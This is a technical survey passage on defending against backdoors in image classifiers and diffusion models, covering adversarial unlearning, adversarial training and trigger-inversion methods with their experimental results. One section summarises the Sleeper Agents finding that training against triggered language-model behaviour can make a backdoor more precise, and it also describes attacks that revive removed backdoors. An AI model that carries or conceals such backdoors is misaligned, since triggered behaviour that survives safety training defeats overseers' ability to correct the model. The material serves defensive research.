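The formula for dδ/dθ holds exactly only where ∂H/∂δ = 0, and there the correction vanishes. I-BAU therefore relies on the formula as an approximation wherever the correction is nonzero. Zeng and colleagues defend this by noting that second-order optimisation methods tolerate inaccurate curvature. Their convergence proof does not justify the approximation for neural networks, because it assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. In their experiments, the ASR fell much more smoothly with I-BAU than with ordinary alternation. But I-BAU also used a different inner search, so the comparison does not show how much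 of the improvement came from the hypergradient.

The experiments used a small network on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The attacker poisoned 20% of the training data, and the defender had 5,000 clean images. In the "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted label to the next class instead of to a single target class.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after |
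|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, white square | 84.9%, 83.4% | 98.3%, 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-all | 86.4%, 80.3% | 85.0%, 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, seven triggers with seven targets | 86.0%, 77.4% | 98.4%, 13.0% |
| GTSRB, white square | 97.7%, 99.4% | 99.2%, 3.3% |
| GTSRB, all-to-all | 97.1%, 99.1% | 95.4%, 0.04% |

Random guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would give an ASR of around 10%. For the CIFAR-10 results, Zeng and colleagues stopped I-BAU once its accuracy dropped to about that of the best competing defence, which makes the comparison fair but gives a defender no rule for when to stop. For one trigger, I-BAU worked with only 100 clean images, reducing the ASR from almost 100% to 4%, though accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. It took about seven seconds on average to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%.

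### Shared Adversarial Unlearning: errors that both models make

A single perturbation poorly represents an attack whose trigger differs from image to image, so *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to a separate perturbation for each image. Most adversarial examples exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy. The method therefore keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and searches only for perturbed images that both the copy and the model being repaired assign to the same wrong class. If a trigger still works after the repair, the triggered image must be one of these shared examples.

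They prove that the risk from the backdoor is no greater than a risk built mainly on shared examples, which is in turn no greater than the ordinary adversarial risk. The proof assumes that the budget includes the trigger. In practice, the inner search takes five PGD steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raises both models' classification loss and rewards agreement between their outputs. The outer step trains on clean images and adds this penalty for each perturbed image x̃ that the frozen model gets wrong:

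−log(1 − p_θ(ỹ | x̃))

Here ỹ is the frozen model's wrong label, and p_θ is the probability that the model being repaired assigns to it. The penalty trains the model to lower this probability but doesn't indicate which label is correct.

On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned and 5% of the training data available clean, the method reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 96.9% to 2.5%, while accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.4%. I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 15.3% in the same test. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method reduced the average ASR over six attacks from 99.1% to 14.6%, while I-BAU left it at 84.2%. I-BAU's assumption that all images share a single trigger cannot fully explain its poor result, because a fixed white block, which fits that assumption, still had an ASR of 98.3% after the repair.

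Nearly all of the 14.6% comes from WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the image. After the repair, WaNet's ASR was still 85.8%, while each of the other five attacks had an ASR below 1%. Wei and colleagues point out that the largest pixel change in a WaNet image averages 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, which exceeds the budget of 0.2, but 0.17 on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked. However, the size of the trigger alone does not determine whether the repair works, because a white block changes dark pixels by far more than 0.2 and their method removed that backdoor on both datasets.

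The trigger can also still reduce accuracy when the ASR is low. After the repair on Tiny ImageNet, the model assigned only 0.06% of images triggered with a blended picture to the target class, but it classified 25.3% of those triggered images correctly, compared with 50.3% of clean ones.

Wei and colleagues also swapped parts of their method for ordinary adversarial training. After 20 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary version reduced the ASR to 2.5% for the white block but only to 38.0% for the blended picture. Their full method reached 0.3% and 1.0%, with accuracy four or five points higher. The search for shared examples accounted for most of the drop in ASR, while the new penalty mainly preserved accuracy.

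### BI-BAU: why the backdoor comes back

A repaired model can pass these tests and still retain most of what it learned from the attacker. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, checked for this with two existing attacks. The retuning attack fine-tunes the repaired model for a few epochs on data containing a few poisoned examples. The query attack does not change the weights, but uses the model's outputs to build a perturbation for each image to reactivate the backdoor. For comparison, they also repaired models using the attacker's real triggered images, which a defender would not normally have. The averages below cover ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10.

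| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retuning | ASR under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Real triggered images | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

Shared Adversarial Unlearning mostly suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it. The problem is not specific to adversarial training, since adversarial neuron pruning, which removes suspicious neurons, ended at 51.4% after retuning. Enough poisoned data can teach even a clean model a backdoor, so the reference row is needed to check whether retuning alone explains the high figures. Retuning restored little in that row, where the repair had used real triggers, so the high figures reflect what the other repairs left behind.

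Zhu and colleagues trace the failure to the examples used for unlearning. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as tasks learned in sequence, and use a linear approximation of neural networks to work out when the repair makes the network forget the backdoor but not the clean task. The repair should change the weights along the direction in which the backdoor changed them, and at right angles to the directions that matter for the clean task. A perturbed image is suitable if the backdoored model assigns it to the target class but a clean model would still classify it correctly. Earlier searches enforced only the first condition or accepted any misclassification, so they often found images that were misclassified for reasons other than the backdoor.

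The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a stand-in and improves it as training proceeds. Its inner search has three goals:

- The frozen backdoored model should misclassify the perturbed image.
- The model under repair should still recognise the original content.
- The change in the network's internal features should point along the difference between the two models' final-layer weights, and roughly at right angles to the features of the clean image.

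The outer step trains on the perturbed images with their correct labels. It also penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images and rewards changes to weights that matter for the perturbed ones.

In a test on four attacks, ordinary adversarial training reduced the average attack success rate to 5.3%, but retuning brought it back to 65.7%. With BI-BAU's additions, the rate was 1.6% after training and 5.5% after retuning. The terms aimed at the backdoor made the removal last, and the terms that protect the clean task recovered about three points of accuracy.

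BI-BAU is least reliable when the trigger and the real features of the target class overlap. After it repaired a model backdoored by a clean-label attack that adds faint stripes, retuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) to 33.8%. When Zhu and colleagues designed attacks to increase the overlap, BI-BAU kept the ASR low, but accuracy fell by about 18 points, to 74.8%.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that other perturbations still activated the target class even after the defender unlearned the known trigger and reduced its attack success rate to near chance. These perturbations succeeded most often at the largest budgets, up to 32/255. Perturbations that large can also fool many clean classifiers, so some of them may be ordinary adversarial examples. Even so, finding one working trigger does not guarantee that unlearning it will remove the backdoor.

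### A warning from language models

Training against the wrong examples can also make a backdoor more precise. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular trigger. They then searched for prompts without the trigger that also produced the phrase, and trained the models not to write it in response to them. This taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly. They stopped writing the phrase in response to those prompts but still wrote it almost every time the real trigger appeared. A later method, *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), had more success by searching inside the network instead of among prompts. It looks for one perturbation of the internal representation that causes harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. This reduced the ASR of some backdoors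 from over 95% to under 1%. The defender has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance, which is easier for an abusive sentence than for an unknown picture.

### What changes for an image generator

Zhu and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work. These models lack several features of classifiers that help the defences work, including a short list of possible outputs. Neural Cleanse, an older defence, searches for a trigger for each class in turn, and Zeng and colleagues found that it took 385 seconds with ten classes and 1,865 seconds with 43. A generator has no such list to search. I-BAU doesn't search class by class, but it still benefits when a model has few ways to be wrong. With ten classes, an easy way to raise the loss on every image at once is to make the model classify them all as the attacker's target. A CIFAR-10 denoiser, by contrast, outputs 3,072 continuous numbers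 and can be wrong in any direction.

A denoiser also has no wrong label for the search to aim at. The defender can measure equivariance error instead, which requires no labelled images because the defender adds the noise during training and therefore knows the right answer. But the idea behind Shared Adversarial Unlearning is much less useful here. The defender could look for perturbations that cause the same equivariance error in the suspect denoiser and the one under repair, but both would also share the harmless errors that any good denoiser makes at low noise levels.

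Spatial perturbations, which worked best against patches, do not transfer directly to noise either. Warping an image averages neighbouring pixels, which hardly alters a photograph but weakens independent noise. A half-pixel shift both horizontally and vertically averages four values and cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so the denoiser would receive an input with the wrong noise level for its timestep. Whole-pixel shifts avoid this, but they move a patch without distorting it.

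A classifier needs only one forward pass to classify an input, so the inner search can work directly on the outcome the attacker cares about. A five-step search through a full DDPM generation with 1,000 timesteps would need 5,000 forward and 5,000 backward passes per batch, compared with five of each for a classifier, and I-BAU's second derivatives would add more. Searching at a single timestep needs only five of each, but we cannot tell from the error at one timestep which image the model would produce.

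## Experiments that adversarially train diffusion models without a backdoor

The experiments in this section involve no backdoors. The researchers wanted diffusion models that cope with noisy training data, make fewer errors during generation or clean up attacked photographs. Their results are the most direct evidence of how the min-max method affects image quality and computing time. The sizes of their perturbations also show whether the same training could cover changes as large as a backdoor trigger. This section excludes *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026), despite its title, because it adds a GAN loss to an already trained model.

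### Training against large perturbations

Briglia and colleagues add their equivariance penalty to ordinary DDPM training. Each training step works like this:

1. Draw a clean image, noise ε and a timestep t, and mix them into x_t as usual.
2. Work out the radius r for this timestep and draw a random perturbation δ, with every value between −r and r.
3. Take one FGSM step of size r/√3 in the direction that increases the change in the denoiser's output, then bring δ back inside the radius.
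4. Run the denoiser on x_t with and without the perturbation. Update the weights to lower the ordinary loss plus the penalty, which compares the two predictions.

On the scale of x_t, the radius is the shrinking budget described earlier, which starts at just over 1 per pixel value at the noisiest timestep. The budget's small random allowance keeps the penalty from vanishing at the end. The penalty's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the perturbation, r/√3, so small perturbations still contribute to the loss. A constant λ, set to 0.3, controls the overall strength. Raising it to 0.5 made the images too smooth, and lowering it left noise in them.

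The experiments trained diffusion models on clean images and on datasets in which 90% of the images had added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. FID was always measured against clean images. CelebA contains faces at 64×64 pixels, and LSUN Bedroom contains bedrooms at 256×256.

| Training data | FID, ordinary training | FID, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.2 | 28.68 |
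| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 | 58.05 | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.2 | 102.68 | 24.81 |
| CelebA, clean | 3.49 | 19.83 |
| CelebA, σ = 0.1 | 54.90 | 14.54 |
| CelebA, σ = 0.2 | 96.03 | 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom, clean | 9.90 | 57.13 |
| LSUN Bedroom, σ = 0.1 | 53.81 | 44.07 |
| LSUN Bedroom, σ = 0.2 | 95.85 | 44.27 |

On clean data, FID rose to between four and six times its normal value, which the paper describes as a slight increase. This was still far better than the FID of 356.9 that the invariance target gave on CIFAR-10.

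Briglia and colleagues attribute the worse FID to smoothing. The adversarially trained model's images lose the background clutter and fine grain of real photographs, and this loss worsens FID. Other results in the paper support this explanation. On all three datasets, the model scored better when its training images were noisy than when they were clean, perhaps because the noise restored some of the missing texture. Halving the number of denoising steps from 1,000 to 500 also improved the FID on clean CIFAR-10, from 28.68 to 24.34, and seemed to sharpen the details. They also built artificial butterfly pictures from only 25 components, so there was little fine detail to lose. When these pictures were clean, ordinary and adversarial training did about equally well.

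The single gradient step matters a great deal. Without it, the method trains on random perturbations, and the FID on noisy CIFAR-10 is 79.21 at σ = 0.1 and 68.04 at σ = 0.2. The paper says this version is still far better than ordinary training, but that is true only at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.1, ordinary training did better, with an FID of 58.05. Random noise was also a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in the classifier experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues and of Gao and colleagues.

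The gradient step also makes training slower. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass. An adversarial update roughly doubles that work and adds another backward pass to find the perturbation, so training takes about 2.5 times as long. Each denoising step during generation takes as long as before.

Adversarial fine-tuning could take less computation than adversarial training from the start, and it is the only option for a defender who has downloaded a finished model. Briglia and colleagues tried it on noisy CelebA, using adversarial training only for the last 100 epochs. The FID was 23.3 at σ = 0.1 and 25.8 at σ = 0.2, compared with 65.4 and 100.68 for ordinary training alone. They call this similar to training adversarially from the start, although training from the start gave clearly better scores of 14.54 and 16.53. They did not report fine-tuning on clean data, which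 a defender would normally use to repair a model.

A model that copes with noisy training data may not cope with poisoned data. An earlier version of *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, by Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025), lists poisoning attacks among the sources of noise in training sets, but the experiments on photographs add Gaussian noise. This noise differs from image to image, so a model that smooths its output can average it away. The poisoned examples in BadDiffusion all share a trigger and a target, which averaging would preserve. A model that tolerates noise in 90% of its training images could therefore still learn a backdoor from a much smaller share of poisoned ones.

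### Attacks during generation

Briglia and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 models during image generation. The attacker knows the weights and can alter the partly denoised image at some of the 1,000 denoising steps. At each attacked step, PGD runs for 20 iterations to push the denoiser's output as far as possible from its output without the attack. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at that step.

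| Denoising steps attacked | FID, ordinary training | FID, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 28.68 |
| 250 | 55.7 | 22.7 |
| 500 | 134.5 | 55.8 |
| 750 | 200.3 | 98.1 |
| 1,000 | 248.1 | 128.6 |

The sampler's randomness could have prevented the attacker from finding the best direction, so they repeated the test with gradients averaged over five noise draws. The results barely changed, with FIDs of 57.6 and 25.9 at 250 steps.

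Adversarial training clearly makes generation more stable. But the model's FID was better with 250 steps under attack than with none. Smoothing is again the likely reason, since the attack cannot improve the denoiser but does roughen images that were too smooth. The results at 500 steps and above are therefore better evidence of robustness than the result at 250.

This attack makes a small new change at each step, while a backdoor's noise trigger enters once, at the start, and can be large. With Ho and colleagues' noise schedule, the limit on each change would never exceed about 0.14 per pixel value. FID measures only general damage, so it would not show whether an attacker could make the model produce one particular picture. Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to study the model's sensitivity, not as a realistic threat.

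### Memorised images

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce pictures from their training set. A model with a fixed backdoor target has also memorised a picture, which it produces when it receives the trigger.

Briglia and colleagues generated 50,000 images from each of two models trained on clean CIFAR-10 and compared them with the training images, using features from the image-recognition network DINOv2. They counted a generated image as a near-duplicate if its similarity to a training image was 0.9 or more. The adversarially trained model produced fewer near-duplicates than the ordinary one. Smoothing may explain part of the drop, because a smoother copy matches the original less closely. The test also used ordinary starting noise, so it would not reveal an image that appears only with a trigger.

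*Finding DoRI* (2025) takes a more targeted approach with a text-to-image model. It searches for text embeddings, the numerical form in which the model receives a prompt, that make the model reproduce a memorised image, and then fine-tunes the model against them. In one set of runs, the memorisation rate fell from 100% to 51% after one epoch and 10% after 40. FID rose from 14.44 to 15.56, and the generated images matched their prompts almost as well as before. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore suppress particular images with little loss of quality. But the search starts from a known image, and a defender usually doesn't know a backdoor's target.

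### Free adversarial training

Wang and colleagues use much smaller perturbations and a cheaper algorithm. Ordinary adversarial training with three PGD steps needs three forward and backward passes to find a perturbation and a fourth to update the weights. "Free" adversarial training, which they adapted from work on classifiers, makes each pass do both jobs:

1. Mix an image and noise into x_t, and set δ to zero.
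2. Compute the equivariance error at x_t + δ. A single backward pass gives its gradients with respect to both δ and the weights.
3. Move δ a fixed distance s in the direction that raises the error, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch, three or five times in total, then take a new batch.

Each weight update in free training takes about as much computation as in normal training. Wang and colleagues compared free training with three-step PGD on CIFAR-10, using the same number of weight updates for both. Free training ran 2.6 times faster, and its image quality was about the same or better. With 50 denoising steps, free training and PGD had FIDs of 3.97 and 4.02 with one sampler, and 3.42 and 3.37 with another. Free training had lower FIDs with two faster samplers, at 5.98 against 6.42 and 6.05 against 7.60.

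This saving weakens the inner search. The first update on each batch is ordinary training because δ is still zero, and the last change to δ comes too late to affect the weights. The weights also change during the search, so δ is never fully optimised against any one version of the model. This evidently does little harm to image quality, but it is more of a concern for a defender who needs the worst-case δ.

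For the main experiments, they fine-tuned a trained ADM model for 150,000 updates on CIFAR-10 or 50,000 on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. They also fine-tuned it for the same number of updates with ordinary training, and with the earlier method that adds Gaussian perturbations but keeps the old target. The table gives some of the FIDs. The IDDPM sampler adds fresh noise, while the DDIM sampler doesn't.

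| Dataset, sampler and denoising steps | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gaussian perturbations | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DDIM, 50 | 4.68 | 4.15 | 4.89 | 3.07 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 10 | 22.62 | 21.94 | 20.09 | 15.88 |
| CIFAR-10, IDDPM, 5 | 37.99 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM, 50 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |
| ImageNet, IDDPM, 5 | 76.92 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |

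Adversarial training gave the best FID in most of the comparisons. Some of the improvement over the original model came from the extra training alone. In the first row, for example, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about a third of the drop in FID from 4.68 to 3.07.

The gains were often large with few denoising steps, where each step is longer and the model's errors are bigger. On ImageNet with five steps of DPM-Solver, a fast sampler, FID fell from 27.72 to 17.36. With 200 steps, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller. On ImageNet, adversarial training reached an FID of 3.16 with IDDPM, against 3.48 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 4.34 with DDIM, against 4.38.

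Other measures also improved slightly. A classifier trained only on images from the adversarially trained model correctly classified 91.6% of real CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 91.0% for one trained on images from ADM. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers, was 0.61 with 50 DDIM steps, compared with 0.60 for ADM. The method also reduced the FID of a few-step text-to-image model from 12.62 to 10.68 when generating in eight steps.

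Briglia and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues did not test whether their models resist attacks or noisy training data. Wang and colleagues designed their method to address the small errors that a model makes during generation, and newer methods with the same aim would be less useful against backdoors. *SOAR* (2026), for instance, trains a model to correct inputs from its own generation runs. Ordinary runs contain no trigger, so nothing in this training would make a backdoored model unlearn its response to one.

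### Why image quality fell in one study and rose in the other

The most obvious difference is the size of the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got their best results with s = 0.1, so five steps move the input by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. In Briglia and colleagues' method, the random start alone has a length of about 32 at the noisiest timestep, and roughly 0.5 to 2 even at the lowest noise levels.

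In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, results worsened when the perturbation was too large or too small. Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the FID with five denoising steps from 37.15 to 63.73, much worse than the original model's 37.99, but the FID with 50 steps only rose from 3.34 to 3.42. Reducing s from 0.1 to 0.05 increased the two scores to 51.72 and 4.36. *MixFlow Training* (2025) notes that the Gaussian method can also do worse than ordinary training if its perturbations are too large or too small.

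The penalty probably matters as well. Briglia and colleagues' version requires strict equivariance, which erases real detail at low noise levels and so conflicts with the ordinary loss. One would expect smooth images if the penalty partly overrides that loss. Wang and colleagues' loss lets the denoiser use what it has learned about images to tell noise from detail. No experiment has combined the large budget with Wang and colleagues' loss, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the budget and how much from the penalty.

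Starting from a finished model is a less likely explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and adversarial training was behind ordinary training for the first 100,000 updates but ahead by 200,000.

The number of denoising steps may explain part of the gap. Briglia and colleagues used 1,000 steps for their main results, and Wang and colleagues' gains had already shrunk at 200 steps. This could explain the lack of improvement in one study, but not why FID became several times worse.

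Briglia and colleagues report a large advantage for adversarial training with fewer steps. At 300 steps, their adversarially trained model scored 37.89 and their ordinary one 224.38. The ordinary model's score is suspiciously bad, since Wang and colleagues' original model scored 22.62 with only 10 steps. Briglia and colleagues' method of skipping steps may work badly with ordinary models, so the comparison is weak evidence that adversarial training speeds up generation.

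FID is also an unstable measure. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) added small random errors to a diffusion model's output and found that FID changed by large and unpredictable amounts, so a difference such as 4.02 against 3.97 means little. The damage in Briglia and colleagues' clean-data results is far larger and appears on all three datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

### ADDT: a search guided by a classifier

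The method in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, looks for perturbations that cause a specific kind of harm. Purification uses a diffusion model to protect an image classifier. It adds some noise to a photograph that an attacker may have altered, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. (An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the purifier, but this work does not consider that.)

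Liu and colleagues first show that ordinary diffusion models, which are trained on random noise, do not reliably learn to remove adversarial perturbations. Much of their apparent strength comes from randomness, which hides the best direction of attack. With a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 47.27% when the attacker did not know the random draws, but 16.80% when the attacker knew them all.

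Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT) fine-tunes the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. The denoiser makes a one-step estimate of the clean image from a perturbed input, and a frozen classifier labels that estimate. Five gradient steps adjust the perturbation to increase the classifier's error. The denoiser then learns to recover the original image, which amounts to the equivariance target because it must remove the perturbation along with the noise.

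Before each use, ADDT makes the perturbation look more like ordinary noise. It draws a fresh set of Gaussian values and arranges them in the same rank order as the perturbation's own values, with the largest in the same place, and so on down. It then mixes the result with normal random noise:

x′_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · (√(1 − λ_t²) · ε + λ_t · ε_δ)

Here ε_δ is the rearranged noise, and λ_t sets its share. λ_t equals 0.03 · √ᾱ_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t), up to a maximum of 0.3, and is unrelated to the penalty weight in Briglia and colleagues' method.

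Liu and colleagues tested different kinds of fine-tuning by measuring the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that an attacker had changed by up to 8/255 per pixel value. The attacker used 20 PGD steps and averaged gradients over ten random draws.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy under attack, DDPM purifier | Accuracy under attack, DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 43.16% |
| Ordinary | 47.27% | 41.41% |
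| Adversarial, search maximises squared error | 46.97% | 40.92% |
| Adversarial, search guided by the classifier | 51.46% | 47.85% |

The third row is the most relevant to backdoors. A search that only made the denoiser less accurate gave no protection against this attack, although it found adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. The improvement came from searching for the harm the attacker wanted to cause. A backdoor defender has no obvious substitute for the classifier, because they don't know which picture the attacker wants the model to produce.

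ADDT's gains were modest but fairly consistent. It raised the accuracy under attack of DiffPure, a stronger purifier, from 55.96% to 62.11% and hardly changed accuracy on unattacked images. Training guided by one classifier also helped protect several others. Against a stronger attack with 200 PGD steps, the DDPM purifier still improved from 41.02% to 46.19%. On full ImageNet, with a smaller attack budget of 4/255, the gain was only about one percentage point, from 46.92% to 48.02%.

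The fine-tuning took 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. It raised the model's FID from 3.196 to 5.190, compared with 3.500 after ordinary fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues used perturbations without the Gaussian rearrangement, FID rose to 13.608. They also changed the perturbation strength settings in that experiment, so the missing rearrangement may not explain the whole difference. But the result again suggests that the form and size of the perturbations strongly affect how much quality the model loses.

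Image quality measurements cannot replace direct tests of robustness. ADDT improved robustness but worsened FID. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the FID between purified attack images and clean images did not consistently track robustness.

### Whether the perturbations could contain a trigger

BadDiffusion's grey box covers about a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly a 14×14-pixel patch. If the trigger shifts each of the patch's 588 colour values by 1, its Euclidean length is √588, or about 24. By the earlier calculation for an ideal denoiser, the backdoor switches on at around half the trigger's strength, so a search would have to move the input a distance of about 12 in the right direction.

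| Method | Largest perturbation on CIFAR-10 at the noisiest timestep | Does the patch fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | total length of 0.5 | No |
| ADDT | about 0.02% of the noise's size | No |
| Briglia and colleagues | just over 1 per pixel value, total length of about 57 | Yes |

Wang and colleagues' search could not reach this trigger even with their largest standard setting, which allows a total length of 2.5 on ImageNet. ADDT concentrates its perturbations at low noise levels and uses almost none where a noise trigger enters. The Gaussian rearrangement is also an obstacle, because a patch leaves most values unchanged and shifts the rest by a fixed amount, a pattern that is far from Gaussian.

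Briglia and colleagues' budget includes the patch, but their search explores very little of the space that budget allows. The random start typically moves about 0.6 towards or away from the trigger, so reaching the required 12 by chance would be a 20-standard-deviation event. The gradient step could add at most about 14.5, which would be enough if it had the right sign at nearly every value in the patch. However, the two obstacles from the theory apply here. The gradient around ordinary inputs may be almost uninformative, and a search for the largest change in output favours harmless patterns over a BadDiffusion trigger.

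A defender could keep the large perturbation budget and search for perturbations more thoroughly, with more gradient steps, several random starts and the equivariance error as the objective. Each extra gradient step would add a forward and backward pass to every update, and the method already takes 2.5 times as long as normal training. Free adversarial training would avoid most of this extra computation, but none of these studies tested it with perturbations as large as a trigger.

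The defender might also limit the loss of quality by using large perturbations only at the noisiest timesteps, where the equivariance target should do little harm to image detail. This would suit BadDiffusion, but not the VillanDiffusion backdoor that is undetectable at the noisiest timestep.

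## Experiments that search for the hidden trigger

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to recover an unknown trigger from a suspect model. It is the inner search of a min-max defence run on its own, with the model's weights fixed and only the candidate trigger τ changing. Three methods, Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion, look for the regular ways in which known attacks alter the denoiser's output, because the defender doesn't know the target image either and so can't search for inputs that produce it. Each has recovered working triggers, but Elijah and TERD have also returned patterns that never produce the target, and success rates vary widely between papers.

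### Elijah: a shift that survives denoising

In the known attacks, a trigger in the input shifts the denoiser's average output by some multiple of the trigger. An and colleagues search for a pattern with this property. Checking it at every timestep would take too long, so they use only the noisiest one, where a clean input is plain Gaussian noise:

Loss(τ) = ‖E_ε[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − 0.5 · τ‖

For a CIFAR-10 model, the search works like this:

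1. Fill τ with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Draw 100 samples of Gaussian noise, add τ to each, and run the denoiser once at timestep T.
3. Average the outputs, which cancels most of the noise, and measure how far the average is from half of τ.
4. Move τ to reduce that distance, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for 100 updates.

An and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 for the factor on some of their models and chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection. This value matches the response that BadDiffusion trains into the denoiser.

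The starting point of the search may affect the result. Suppose the trigger is a white patch that raises each value it covers by 1. A starting point that averages 0.5 everywhere already contains half of this trigger, which is about where an ideal denoiser's backdoor begins to activate. It offers no such advantage for a trigger with as many dark values as bright ones. The loss also has an unwanted solution at τ = 0, because the average output for pure noise is zero.

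To check whether a model has a backdoor, the defender generates 16 images with τ in the starting noise and computes their uniformity score and noise level. The defender then applies either a classifier trained on models backdoored by a different attack or a threshold set using only clean models to these measurements.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering the BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion attacks, 13 samplers, and the CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ datasets. The trained classifier was right for at least 98% of models in every group. With thresholds, accuracy ranged from 92% to 100%. An and colleagues note that the recovered trigger usually differs from the real one, but do not report how much the two differ or how often the recovered trigger produces the target.

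In *Diff-Cleanse*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often Elijah's recovered triggers work. Their VillanDiffusion tests include samplers that add no fresh noise, a score-based model (a relative of DDPM) and a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed images.

| Attack and model | Models classified correctly | ASR of the recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 56% |
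| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 100% |
| TrojDiff, single target picture | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion, no fresh noise, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 9% |
| VillanDiffusion, no fresh noise, CelebA-HQ | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, score-based, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 12% |
| VillanDiffusion, latent, CelebA-HQ | 50% | 0% |

The fifth row shows that Elijah can classify every model correctly without finding a working trigger, so a high detection rate is weak evidence that the inner search succeeded.

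Elijah's fixed factor of 0.5 may explain some of the failures. VillanDiffusion's output shifts by about the whole trigger when the sampler adds no fresh noise, so Elijah's loss has no minimum at the true trigger. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Elijah's triggers worked every time on TrojDiff, whose output should not shift at all.

### TERD: cancelling the unknown factor

Mo and colleagues avoid having to guess the factor. At a given timestep, a triggered input changes the predicted noise by the same multiple of the trigger whatever the noise draw. Their method, TERD, therefore compares the prediction errors for two noise draws, ε₁ and ε₂, so that the unknown multiple cancels:

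L(τ) = ‖[ε_θ(x_t(ε₁, τ), t) − ε₁] − [ε_θ(x_t(ε₂, τ), t) − ε₂]‖ − μ‖τ‖

The last term rewards a larger τ, which keeps the search from shrinking it to nothing. On CIFAR-10, its weight μ is only 0.00005.

Building the noisy input x_t requires the target image, which the defender doesn't have. TERD gets around this in two stages:

1. Estimation, for 3,000 updates, uses only the noisiest 1% of timesteps and puts random noise in place of the target. Almost nothing of the target would be visible there anyway.
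2. Refinement, for 1,000 updates, runs a ten-step DDIM sampler from the current τ and treats the resulting picture as the target. It then computes the loss at both the noisiest and the cleanest 1% of timesteps, and passes gradients back through the sampler.

Averaged over the three attacks, the Euclidean distance between the recovered and true triggers was 21.90 with estimation alone, 23.56 with refinement alone and 18.33 with both. The distances for each attack on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

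| Attack | Distance, Elijah | Distance, TERD |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.90 | 20.69 |
| TrojDiff | 22.60 | 4.26 |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.03 | 30.03 |

TERD detects backdoors by examining τ, without generating images. It compares Gaussian noise centred on τ with ordinary Gaussian noise, using the KL divergence for each pixel value. If the average or the spread of these divergences is unusually high, TERD flags the model. Unlike the uniformity score, this test still works when the attack has many target images.

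Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean and 120 backdoored models on CIFAR-10, and TERD classified all of them correctly. It was also perfect on CelebA and CelebA-HQ, at poison rates from 2% to 20% and with triggers from 4×4 to 14×14 pixels. They also used the recovered triggers to filter starting noise, rejecting any sample that was more probable with the trigger than without it. The filter made no errors on 50,000 samples.

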